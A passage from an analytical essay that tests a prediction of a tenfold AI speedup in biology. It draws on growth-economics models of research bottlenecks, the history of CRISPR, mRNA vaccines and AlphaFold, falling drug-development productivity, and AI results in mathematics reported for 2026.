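If the supply of experiments stays at 1, this is Amdahl's formula with *T* in place of *s*. Each discovery still needs as many experiments as before, but extra thinking helps a little because a team that finishes its thinking sooner can start the next experiment sooner.

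When the elasticity σ is below one, letting *T* grow without limit while *X* stays fixed gives a maximum speedup of (1/(1 − *p*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). This maximum is extremely sensitive to σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if thinking is half of research | Ceiling if thinking is 90% of research | Share thinking needs for a tenfold ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 99.5% |
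| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 2 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 215 | 63% |
| 0.83 | 32 | 100,000 | 37% |
| 1 | None | None | Any |

At an elasticity of exactly one, the ceiling disappears, though returns still diminish. If thinking is half of research, 100 times as much thinking produces ten times the progress, but progress still stops without experiments.

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and laboratory work is above one, progress is possible without any laboratory work. With an elasticity of two and equal shares, 100 times the thinking gives about 30 times the progress, and it would still give 25 times the progress if every laboratory closed. An elasticity that high might suit a problem that researchers can solve by simulation, but it is hard to believe for medicine as a whole, where nobody can yet work out from theory alone whether a drug is safe.

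### More copies

So far, *T* has stood for the total amount of useful thinking. A million researchers may produce less than a million times as much of it as one, because they duplicate one another's work, spend time coordinating, and turn to less promising questions once colleagues have taken the best ones. Growth economists often model this by making the output of new ideas proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, λ. If λ is below one, each additional researcher contributes less than the last.

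If research output grows with the number of researchers raised to a power λ, a tenfold gain takes 10^(1/λ) times as many researchers. That is 100 times as many if λ is 0.5, and 10,000 times as many if λ is 0.25. A field that now has 100,000 researchers would need 10 million in the first case and 1 billion in the second. The "millions of copies" in Amodei's definition might be enough in the first case but would fall far short in the second.

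A copy that thinks ten times faster than a person gets through ten consecutive steps of reasoning in the time the person needs for one, so speed, unlike adding copies, increases output without duplicating work. If the same field, at a power of 0.25, gets a million copies that each work ten times as fast as a person, the larger workforce multiplies useful thinking by only 1.8, but the speed multiplies it by another 10, for a total of about 18. If experiments make up a tenth of the work, Amdahl's law reduces the overall speedup to about 6.6.

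Coordination can limit the speedup even more than this. In a separate calculation of team size, Liang assumes that every pair of colleagues has to keep each other informed, and that more productive colleagues create more work for everyone else to absorb. When AI makes each person ten times as productive, the best team size for a large project falls from 100 to 18, and the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Copies of a single model might coordinate with less effort than people do. Liang assumes the amount of coordination work rather than measuring it, so the calculation shows how coordination could waste a large workforce, but not that it would.

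Adding researchers has not reliably sped up growth in the past. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the world has already added a great many researchers, while measured research productivity has fallen. Economists use another parameter to represent the possibility that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If so, AI copies would face that difficulty too, and a century's worth of progress would make new ideas just as much harder to find even if it happened in a few years.

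### What economists conclude

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) is the most direct economic treatment of Amodei's question, and opens with his remark about the marginal returns to intelligence. Jones divides research into tasks that either people or machines can do, and asks how a laboratory with a fixed budget would use better AI. In his main examples, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, as in Amdahl's law, and machines and other non-labour costs start at a third of spending.

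Making AI infinitely good at the tasks machines already do would multiply progress by only 2.25. If AI could do just half of those tasks, leaving the rest to equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the figure would fall to 1.44. The gains become large only when AI takes over work from people. An AI with unlimited intelligence allows a fourfold speedup if it takes over a quarter of human research tasks, and a 225-fold speedup if it takes over 90%.

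That is far above the limit of 10 that Amdahl's law gives for 90%, partly because Jones also makes the existing machine tasks infinitely productive. The tasks left to people then account for only a fifteenth of the original spending, so Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of 15. But the laboratory no longer has to pay for the other tasks, so it can spend its whole budget on the remaining ones. This buys 15 times as much of the scarce input, which raises the total speedup to 15 × 15, or 225.

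This is encouraging for biology where the scarce input is something money can buy, such as technicians, mice or laboratory space. More money does not shorten experiments that have to wait for mice to age. The 225-fold figure describes how much research a budget produces, so it does not apply to how long a series of dependent experiments takes.

Jones finds that a tenfold speedup requires AI to take over a little more than half of human research tasks, even if its intelligence is unlimited. If AI takes over 60% of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive at their tasks, and at 80%, about ten times. He concludes that the country of geniuses cannot produce a tenfold speedup if people must still do more than half of their present research tasks in the physical world. Amodei's plan to have AI hire human assistants would not help, because people would still be doing the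 tasks that robots would have to take over.

Jones has some evidence for an elasticity near one half. In an earlier study, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the typical estimate was close to that value. But the study measured how members of a research team complement one another. It did not vary the amount of AI or the number of experiments, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a brilliant AI could make do with fewer experiments.

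*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) uses the same reasoning in an earlier model of growth, where machines take over some research tasks and people still do the others. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, human researchers eventually become the limiting factor, and a single round of automation may raise the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. At an elasticity of one, the growth rate rises permanently. Above one, growth can become explosive without further automation, because people are no longer necessary.

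They also show that growth can explode if AI automates every task involved in producing ideas, provided that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. They then describe what could prevent this. AI may fail to automate some essential task, or good ideas may be rare, in which case AI would improve the search without adding to the ideas available to find. Physical laws may also keep an essential activity slow. For example, computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, but the efficiency of power plants improved only modestly, and economic growth did not speed up.

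Economists often call such tasks "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to the whole American economy with an elasticity of 0.3. If AI did a third of all economic activity with infinite productivity, total output would rise by less than 20%. Infinite productivity on 95% of tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6, compared with 20 under Amdahl's law.

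In their longer-range simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth accelerates much sooner, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. They mean the second scenario as an extreme case. Even there, the explosion takes about 40 years from the start of the simulation, because AI must first automate nearly all of the weak links.

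These figures measure the output of the whole economy, so they give little direct evidence of how fast medicine could advance. The slow links in the model are mostly tasks that people do, and people get better at them by an assumed 0.5% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly but needs a person to decide which matrix to invert. A country of geniuses would make that decision itself, so only the physical links would remain slow.

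*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) borrows Amodei's phrase more openly than the other papers do, but it addresses a different question. It models a manager who assigns questions to routine workers or geniuses. All possible questions lie along a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers guess from the known answer, and their guesses lose value steadily with distance until they are useless. Geniuses can answer any question exactly, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance.

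With an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where they have the greatest advantage over AI. AI takes the questions between theirs and those of routine workers, whom it eventually displaces altogether if it is efficient enough. But in the model, AI geniuses are no more efficient than human ones, whereas Amodei describes AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners. If the AI were more efficient, the human geniuses would have no advantage on any question. The model also contains no experiments and no research time, and an answer to one question does not make the next one easier, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly a cure would arrive.

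### The case for much faster progress

Other researchers use the same kind of equation and expect an enormous acceleration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, says in its summary of the paper that a century of progress in a decade is likely even on conservative assumptions. It puts the growth in AI's total cognitive labour at more than twentyfold a year.

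The effect of that growth depends on the elasticity. Suppose thinking is half of research and grows 20-fold each year while everything else stays fixed. After two years there is 400 times as much thinking. At an elasticity of one, progress is 20 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, it is slightly less than twice as fast, and further increases in thinking can never make it more than twice as fast.

Forethought's more detailed models concern research on AI itself, where computing power takes the place of laboratory experiments. The research group Epoch AI had argued that a shortage of computing power would soon stop AI from accelerating its own improvement. It cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing as an example of how poorly one input can replace another. If the same figure applied to research labour and computing power, and the two had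 equal shares, AI software could progress at most five or six times as fast as it does now.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity:

- The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Applying them to a millionfold increase in thinking is a huge extrapolation.
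- They measure the effect of more workers, and say nothing about smarter or faster ones.
- More efficient AI programs let researchers run more experiments on the same computers, so the supply of experiments is not really fixed.
- AI can improve in many ways, and researchers need only one that does not depend heavily on computing power.
- Elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, because people reorganise their work to use whatever has become plentiful.

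The paper settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the present speed or higher. It also argues that a ceiling below 10 times is implausible, given how much unlimited AI researchers could do. This last argument infers the elasticity from a guess about the maximum speed. Liang's 10% share has a similar weakness. Forethought describes the paper as a rough research note, and gives only a 10 to 40% chance that AI software will improve by a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware.

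In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a later model to estimate about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. So they think a tenfold speedup is possible but unlikely, even in research that doesn't involve cells or animals.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model gave conflicting results.

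The two camps therefore differ mainly on the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, Benjamin Jones uses 0.5, and Forethought prefers 0.83 to 1. If thinking is half of research, those values give ceilings of 1.3, 2, and 32 or more. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Dominic Coey, 2026) likewise traces most of the disagreement to whether people regard weak links as a serious constraint. Growth forecasts also depend on the pace of automation. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a reply to Charles Jones, forecasts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation.

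Forethought's reasons for a high elasticity apply only partly to biology. Smarter researchers would presumably choose better experiments in any field, and there are often several ways to attack a disease. But every new medicine still has to pass through human trials, however researchers discover it. A better AI program can make the next computing experiment cheaper almost at once, but researchers with a better theory of ageing must still wait for their mice to age. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) similarly contrasts software, which AI can test thousands of times without physical experiments, with drugs and chips, which require physical testing.

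The point about reorganising work over time is closest to Amodei's argument that the limits would loosen gradually. In these models, that would mean an elasticity that starts low and rises. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, but biologists would need much longer to build automated laboratories and test their new methods.

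## The history of discoveries as evidence on what limits science

Amodei argues from history that biology's greatest shortage is talent. His evidence is that the same few people make many of the major discoveries, often years later than they could have, and often in small projects that others neglected. CRISPR, his main example, supports him only in part. Biologists could probably have turned it into a gene editor several years sooner. But for the first 16 years after they found it, they mostly lacked the DNA data to work out what it was for.

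### CRISPR, 1987 to 2012

CRISPR is an immune system in many bacteria. A bacterium stores short pieces of virus DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences in its own genome. If the virus returns, the bacterium copies the matching spacer into RNA, which guides a cutting protein to the virus's DNA. Biologists can replace this guide with their own to make the protein cut the gene they want to edit.

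A Japanese team found the CRISPR repeats by accident in 1987, while studying an unrelated gene in E. coli. The tools and data available at the time limited what the team could learn about them. Reading that stretch of DNA took several months and would now take a day, according to *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence* (Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre, 2018). Yoshizumi Ishino, who did the sequencing, says the team could hardly have guessed what the repeats did. The databases held no similar sequences and very little DNA from viruses.

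*The Heroes of CRISPR* (Lander, 2016) gives the fullest account of what followed. Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Spain, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and reported them in 1993. He realised that microbes so distantly related would share the pattern only if it did something important. His university later gave him hardly any money or laboratory space, so he worked on a computer, and by 2000 he had found the repeats in 20 microbes. He and others wrongly suggested that the repeats regulated genes or repaired DNA.

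Mojica found the answer in August 2003 by comparing the spacers with every DNA sequence in a public database. He had run the same kind of search before without success, and the main difference this time was that the database had grown. One spacer now matched a virus that infects E. coli. Within a week he had checked 4,500 spacers. Only 88 resembled any known DNA, and two thirds of those matched viruses or other mobile DNA connected with the microbe that carried the spacer.

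Amodei's version of this history is therefore misleading. Biologists had known about the repeats since the 1980s, but nobody knew that they belonged to an immune system until Mojica's search. A cleverer scientist might still have found the match some years earlier. Researchers could check by repeating his search on old copies of the database to see when it first contained enough virus DNA to reveal it.

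A lack of support from journals then delayed Mojica's paper. Four rejected it and a fifth took a year to review it, so it did not appear until February 2005. Experiments soon confirmed the idea. In 2007 a team at the food company Danisco, which wanted to protect its yogurt bacteria from viruses, showed that bacteria became resistant by adding virus DNA to their repeats. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the system attacks DNA and proposed using it to edit genes in other organisms. This was 21 years after the repeats were first seen, but only three years after Mojica's paper appeared.

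Marraffini and Sontheimer could not yet make an editor. They considered rebuilding their system in a test tube, but it had nine genes and was too poorly understood. Researchers had also not yet identified a second RNA that the cutting protein needs. Emmanuelle Charpentier had used a computer program to find the region that produces it, but could not follow this up until 2007, when she met Jörg Vogel, who was using new sequencing machines to catalogue all the RNA in a microbe. Their paper appeared in 2011, and in 2012 two teams programmed the protein to cut DNA of their choice in a test tube. The main obstacle in these years was a lack of tools and of knowledge about the system's parts.

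Insight was also lacking, because the people who most wanted a gene editor were not following research on bacterial immunity. *What history tells us XXXVII. CRISPR-Cas* describes the invention as an encounter between two research programmes. Gene-editing researchers had known since the mid-1990s that they needed a reliable way to cut DNA at a chosen place, and they were building a new protein for each target. One of them, Feng Zhang, first heard about CRISPR at a talk in February 2011, more than two years after Marraffini and Sontheimer had proposed using it. He read the entire literature in a hotel room and got a weak effect in human cells by April, but took another year to make the method work well. An AI that had read both literatures could have made the connection in 2008. This is the best evidence in the story for Amodei's belief that scientists who were better at making connections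 could make many more discoveries.

Lander's judgements need some caution, because he led the Broad Institute, where Zhang worked. A blog post, *A Whig History of CRISPR*, asks whether he uses a writer's techniques to promote a self-interested version of events. His dates for the main papers agree with those of Ishino and colleagues, so any bias is more likely to be in how he divides credit.

Mojica identified the spacers about 16 years into the 25-year period from 1987 to 2012. Publishing his result took another year and a half, and the remaining seven years were spent on experiments and attracting people to the problem. More talent would have helped most in those last seven years. A tenfold speedup would have shortened the nine years after Mojica's search to about 11 months, or about two months for each of the five main steps: proving immunity, showing that the target is DNA, finding the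 protein that cuts it, finding the second RNA, and cutting DNA in a test tube. This is plausible for bacteria, which grow overnight. But the work would have ended in mid-2004, before Vogel's sequencing machines were available, so the researchers would have needed another way to find the second RNA. Speeding up the first 16 years tenfold would have been harder, since the databases would have had to grow much faster too.

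### mRNA vaccines and AlphaFold

Lack of support played a larger part in the history of mRNA vaccines, though the early delays were due to missing tools. These vaccines give cells the instructions for making one of a virus's proteins so that the immune system learns to recognise it. By 1978, scientists had used tiny fatty bubbles to carry mRNA into mouse and human cells. According to Bunk's *The beginnings of mRNA*, few of them thought of it as a medicine, partly because nobody could yet make it in a laboratory. After a Harvard team found a way to do so, Robert Malone delivered mRNA with positively charged bubbles, which stuck to it better. UCI News' *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021) credits those bubbles to Philip Felgner.

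The main insight came in 2005, when Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that chemically altered building blocks made cells produce more protein from mRNA and greatly weakened the immune reaction against it. The Nobel Assembly (2023) called their discoveries critical to the COVID vaccines. In an interview quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Nobel Prize for work that led to mRNA vaccines*, Weissman recalled people telling him at the time that mRNA would never work and that he should do something worthwhile. Scepticism was only one of the causes of the delays. More support might have saved years, but a vaccine also needed a better way to protect mRNA inside the body. Lipid nanoparticles, a later kind of fatty bubble, solved that problem, and clinical evidence that they worked in an mRNA vaccine came only in 2017.

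AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, mainly with X-rays. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes a review which found that by 2012 the databases of protein structures had 300 times as many entries as 25 years earlier. Someone who thought of AlphaFold's method in 1987 would have had a tiny fraction of the examples to train it on, and far slower computers.

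Yet AlphaFold's data were public, and other researchers had done less with them, which suggests that a better method can add a great deal once the data exist. Amodei calls AlphaFold a narrow tool in a narrow domain. It is good evidence about what intelligence can do with a large collection of clean measurements, but much weaker evidence about what it can do for diseases that lack one.

### Simultaneous discovery

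When several people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, it suggests they were all waiting for the same preconditions. This happened repeatedly with CRISPR. Ishino and colleagues note that three groups independently published the link between spacers and viruses in 2005. One was a French defence ministry laboratory learning to trace biological weapons, which noticed the link in plague samples from Vietnam. Its paper came out a month after Mojica's, also after four rejections. A scientist at Danisco had seen a connection between spacers and resistance by late 2004.

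In 2012, Virginijus Siksnys in Lithuania and a team led by Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna each showed, in papers published just over two months apart, that they could program the cutting protein. In January 2013, five groups published evidence that CRISPR could cut DNA in human or animal cells. If any one of these groups had not existed, gene editing would probably have arrived only a few months later.

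Suppose that once the preconditions for a discovery exist, people make it independently at a steady average rate. The average wait for the first discoverer then equals the average gap between discoverers. If the gaps are a few months long, the first wait was probably short too, and even unlimited talent could have saved only those few months. But the rate was not steady for CRISPR. Many more people were working on it by 2012 than in 2005, so rivals may have finished close together even though the discovery had been possible for years.

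The preconditions were also discoveries. Mojica needed large databases, which required cheap sequencing, which required better machines. A country of geniuses could work on all of these at once. So simultaneous discovery suggests that extra talent does little to speed up the final step, but it could still speed up the whole process a lot if the tools can also be built and tested faster.

### Repeat success and neglected projects

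Zhang's career fits Amodei's claim that the same people keep making major discoveries. As a doctoral student he helped develop optogenetics, which is on Amodei's list alongside CRISPR. But Mojica, Marraffini, Charpentier, Vogel and Zhang all did their main CRISPR work near the start of their careers. Lander describes the development of CRISPR as the work of a dozen or so scientists and their collaborators, who built on one another's work over many years.

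Some repeat success would happen by luck. If 100 major discoveries were distributed at random among 1,000 equally good laboratories, about five laboratories would make two or more. To show that skill explains the pattern, Amodei would need to compare the number of repeat discoverers with the number expected by chance, but he gives no count of them.

Success also brings money, students and attention, which make further success easier. Siksnys sent his paper to the journal Cell in April 2012, and the editors rejected it within a week without asking outside experts. Charpentier and Doudna, who was already famous for her work on RNA, sent theirs to Science two months later, and it appeared online within three weeks. Siksnys's paper did not appear until September. The two papers were not identical, and an editor can misjudge anyone's work, so this proves little about journals in general. But anyone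 going only by publication dates would conclude that the more famous team made the discovery first.

CRISPR also fits the claim that successful projects often start small and neglected. Examples include Mojica's work on a computer and that of John van der Oost, a Dutch biologist who diverted part of a grant for another project to study CRISPR. However, lists of successes are misleading because they leave out the neglected projects that failed. Suppose 1,000 neglected projects produce five breakthroughs and ten well-funded ones produce two. Most of the breakthroughs come from neglected projects, yet a well-funded project is 40 times as likely to produce one. The small projects also relied on expensive resources that other people had paid for, especially public databases and sequencing machines.

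A list of successes also leaves out the discoveries that scientists could have made but still haven't, and this gap helps Amodei's case. If there are hundreds of these, as he believes, history understates how useful talent is, because nobody can yet see what better scientists would have found.

### Falling research productivity

Economists have tried to avoid the problem of hand-picked examples by measuring whole industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate of an industry or product divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is the computer chip. For decades the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore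 fell by a factor of more than 18, halving about every ten years. They also found sharp declines in every other case they studied.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. *Should-Read*, a blog post from Equitable Growth, questions the use of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. Chip density doubled about 20 times over four decades, a roughly millionfold increase. Measured by transistors added to each chip, the average researcher achieved more than 50,000 times as much at the end of that period as at the beginning. Neither measure is obviously right for medicine, where it is hard to say what a 1% improvement would be.

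Amodei's prediction depends partly on how much extra effort each further year of progress will need. If biology follows the chip industry, and the effort needed to keep the same pace doubles every ten years, biology would need 32 times as many researchers after 50 more years of progress and about 1,000 times as many after 100. Going ten times faster would take at least ten times as many again, and more if researchers duplicated one another's work. A field with 100,000 researchers today would then need the equivalent of 32 million after 50 years of progress and a billion after 100. Three million AI copies working at ten times human speed could roughly meet the 50-year requirement, and ten million working at 100 times human speed could meet the 100-year one. Falling productivity alone therefore does not rule out the prediction, but most of the copies' extra work would go toward offsetting it.

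Drug development has become less productive at a similar rate. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved for each billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years, so the cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold. Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst who now runs a biotechnology company, named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law of computer chips, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell said in an interview that productivity has been roughly flat since 2010 (Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*).

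Research tools improved enormously over the same period. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and a chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year as one in the early 1980s. In an essay, Markov Bio calculates that the price of sequencing fell almost a hundredfold in the 12 years to 2022, and argues that medical progress did not speed up to match. This counts against Amodei's premise that the rest of medicine mostly follows from a few major tools, because he lists cheap sequencing among those tools.

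Drugs per dollar is a crude measure, however. It counts a cure and a slight improvement equally, and it measures cost rather than time. Scannell's original explanation also included causes that have little to do with how hard discovery is:

- New drugs have to be better than a growing collection of good, cheap old ones. He calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem.
- Regulators have become less willing to accept risk, probably because the public has too.
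- Companies grew used to solving problems by adding money and staff.
- Researchers overestimated how much it would help to test huge numbers of molecules against isolated biological targets.

### Predictive validity

Scannell's later work concerns the last of these causes. Before testing a drug on people, companies test many candidates on laboratory models, such as cell cultures and mice. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks the candidates in nearly the same order as tests in patients would. Scannell and Bosley express this as a correlation between the two rankings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

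They then simulated the search for a drug. Each candidate has a laboratory score and a score in people, and the correlation determines how closely the two agree. Only candidates with high enough laboratory scores go forward. In one version, a tenth of candidates are good enough to succeed in people, and a tenth pass any single laboratory test.

| Laboratory tests in a row | Correlation with results in people | Candidates screened per good drug found |
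|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 739 |

After four tests with a correlation of 0.3, about half of the surviving candidates would fail in people, compared with 9% after four tests with a correlation of 0.9. In other simulations, where good candidates were much rarer, raising the correlation by 0.1 could help as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many molecules. A small fall in the quality of the models could therefore have cancelled out the gains in speed, which would explain how the industry's results got worse while its tools became so much faster.

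Scannell and Bosley suggest that model quality fell because good models lead to successful treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases whose models are poor. In the early 1970s, for example, chemists developing drugs against stomach acid tested them in live animals, where they could measure the acid and the side effects together. Each round of testing was slow and covered few molecules, but it was very informative. Researchers working on most of the remaining diseases have no model as good.

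The explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the validity of most models, now or in the past. Scannell has since put it more firmly in *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025), which calls the collapse of predictive validity the industry's core problem. Whether AI could solve it depends on whether better judgement would be enough or researchers need better data first.

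Some evidence suggests that judgement would help. Scannell told Lubroth that people in the drug industry generally knew far more about their models than he did, but that their working conditions forced them to ignore this knowledge. Few scientists will admit that a model is bad if their project depends on it. Some companies do choose well. Drug Target Review reports that Vertex and Regeneron concentrate on diseases with unusually strong evidence from human genetics. An AI that ranked models honestly could help other companies choose well without new experiments.

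But some of this is a problem of incentives, which better judgement would not remove. A company that pays for a better cancer model has to share much of the benefit with rivals, who can copy its choice of target once it publishes early trial results, without paying for the model. An AI working for that company would face the same problem, unless it made good models so cheap that their cost no longer mattered.

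There is also a strong case that a lack of data would limit judgement. To find out how well a model predicts results in people, researchers need drugs that they have tried in both. Telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with the usual 95% confidence takes about 250 such drugs, by a standard statistical formula. All of medicine has only about 1,000 approved drug molecules. Failed drugs would count as well, but few diseases can have had close to 250 candidates that reached patients. So the improvement of 0.1 that matters so much in the simulations is usually too small for anyone to detect, however intelligent they are. Scannell adds that computer programs in biology often need more data rather than better algorithms, and that an AI trained on poor models will produce wrong answers faster.

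Each explanation is probably true of some diseases. AI could help almost at once where a good model exists but companies ignore it. Where nobody has a good model, as in much of neurodegeneration, someone has to build one and then check it against results in patients, which takes as long as the disease takes to progress. Scannell and Bosley propose standard collections of drugs with known effects in people, which laboratories could use to compare their models. An AI could organise that work quickly, but only for diseases that already have some effective drugs.

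### Talent beyond the human range

These histories are better evidence about adding human talent than about adding something more intelligent. The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, and their average ability may have fallen as it did. Their declining productivity shows much more about hiring many more researchers than about making each one far more capable. Amodei's examples of talented discoverers are limited in a similar way, because each discoverer could read only a small part of the literature and thought at human speed. AlphaFold is the only case here in which a machine did a scientific task far better than people could, and it could do only that task.

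Anyone predicting the effect of greater intelligence has to guess how much the best human scientists miss. If they already learn most of what they can from their data, a smarter AI would add little until new data arrived. Mojica, for example, could not have matched his spacers to viruses that nobody had sequenced, however intelligent he was.

But he might not have needed the match. In its 2007 experiment, the Danisco team exposed bacteria to viruses and checked whether the survivors had gained new spacers. That requires bacteria, viruses and the sequence of a short stretch of DNA, and biologists had all three by about 1990. But they had no reason to try it, and because each attempt would have taken several months of sequencing, they could not test every wild guess. A much more intelligent researcher might have thought of the right experiment without the database. Amodei's prediction depends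 partly on how common such shortcuts are, but a history of human discoveries includes only the routes people took.

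## AI results in mathematics and machine-learning research, where no laboratory is needed

Almost all of a mathematician's work is thinking, with no need for cells, animals or patients, so Amdahl's law barely limits how much AI could speed it up. Computers can also check many of the results. If Amodei has listed the right limits, AI should advance much faster in mathematics than in biology. In 2026, AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Results were more mixed in machine-learning research, where experiments take computing time and AI was often poor at deciding which ones to run.

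### Mathematics in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from leading experts. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

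By August, OpenAI had published new results on ten problems whose main question had not advanced for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

With its next large release, on 6 October, OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had given the model. It published 722 papers on 372 problems, and said the model had been given about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. The model therefore made progress on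 about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems and fully solved about 6%. That success rate is low, but the solved problems include 90 of the top 500 in an AI-made ranking of the most important problems in mathematics.

Within days, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised more Lean proofs. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

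One of the papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that they all lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros in only a sliver of the strip. The new proof rules them out in an eighth of it on each side, so the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is off by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For primes below 10^16, that bound is about 100 trillion. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to about 100 million.

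Just over six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library endorsed the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together than of what AI can do alone.

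### Many attempts at once

Almost all of the October results came from a single AI agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive way to use OpenAI's chatbot. If the failures took as long, one copy of the model would have needed 12,000 hours, or about 16 months, to work through all 4,000 problems. With 4,000 copies, the same work would take an afternoon. Most of the problems did not depend on one another, so copies could work on them at the same time, as the millions of copies in Amodei's definition would.

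Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, 4,000 attempts would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved. An approach that fails this often is practical only if separating good proofs from bad ones takes little work. If every attempt produced a plausible argument and 6% were right, mathematicians would have to read about 17 arguments to find one full solution, whereas Lean can reject the 16 wrong ones without anyone reading them.

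Repeated attempts at the same problem can help too. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, and 500 have a 99% chance. But copies of the same model may all miss the same idea, and then 500 attempts could be little better than one. Some hard problems have also needed far more than three hours of effort. Leech and colleagues mention earlier work with swarms of 10,000 agents and infer that the October result on the zeta function used much more computing than the others.

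Serial dependence slowed this work much less than it slows biology. A mathematician can use an earlier result as soon as someone has proved it, whereas each step in the CRISPR story needed new experiments. One October paper answers whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known the answer for whole numbers since 1970. Its proof relies on two other results from the same release, and four other papers in the release cite the paper on the zeta function.

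The zeta paper also gives some support to Amodei's belief that scientists miss discoveries because they fail to make connections. It describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The absence of experiments may be only one reason for this progress. Developers can train AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, so models may be more capable in mathematics than in biology. If so, the difference in progress between the two fields would overstate how much laboratories slow AI down.

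### Proofs that nobody has read

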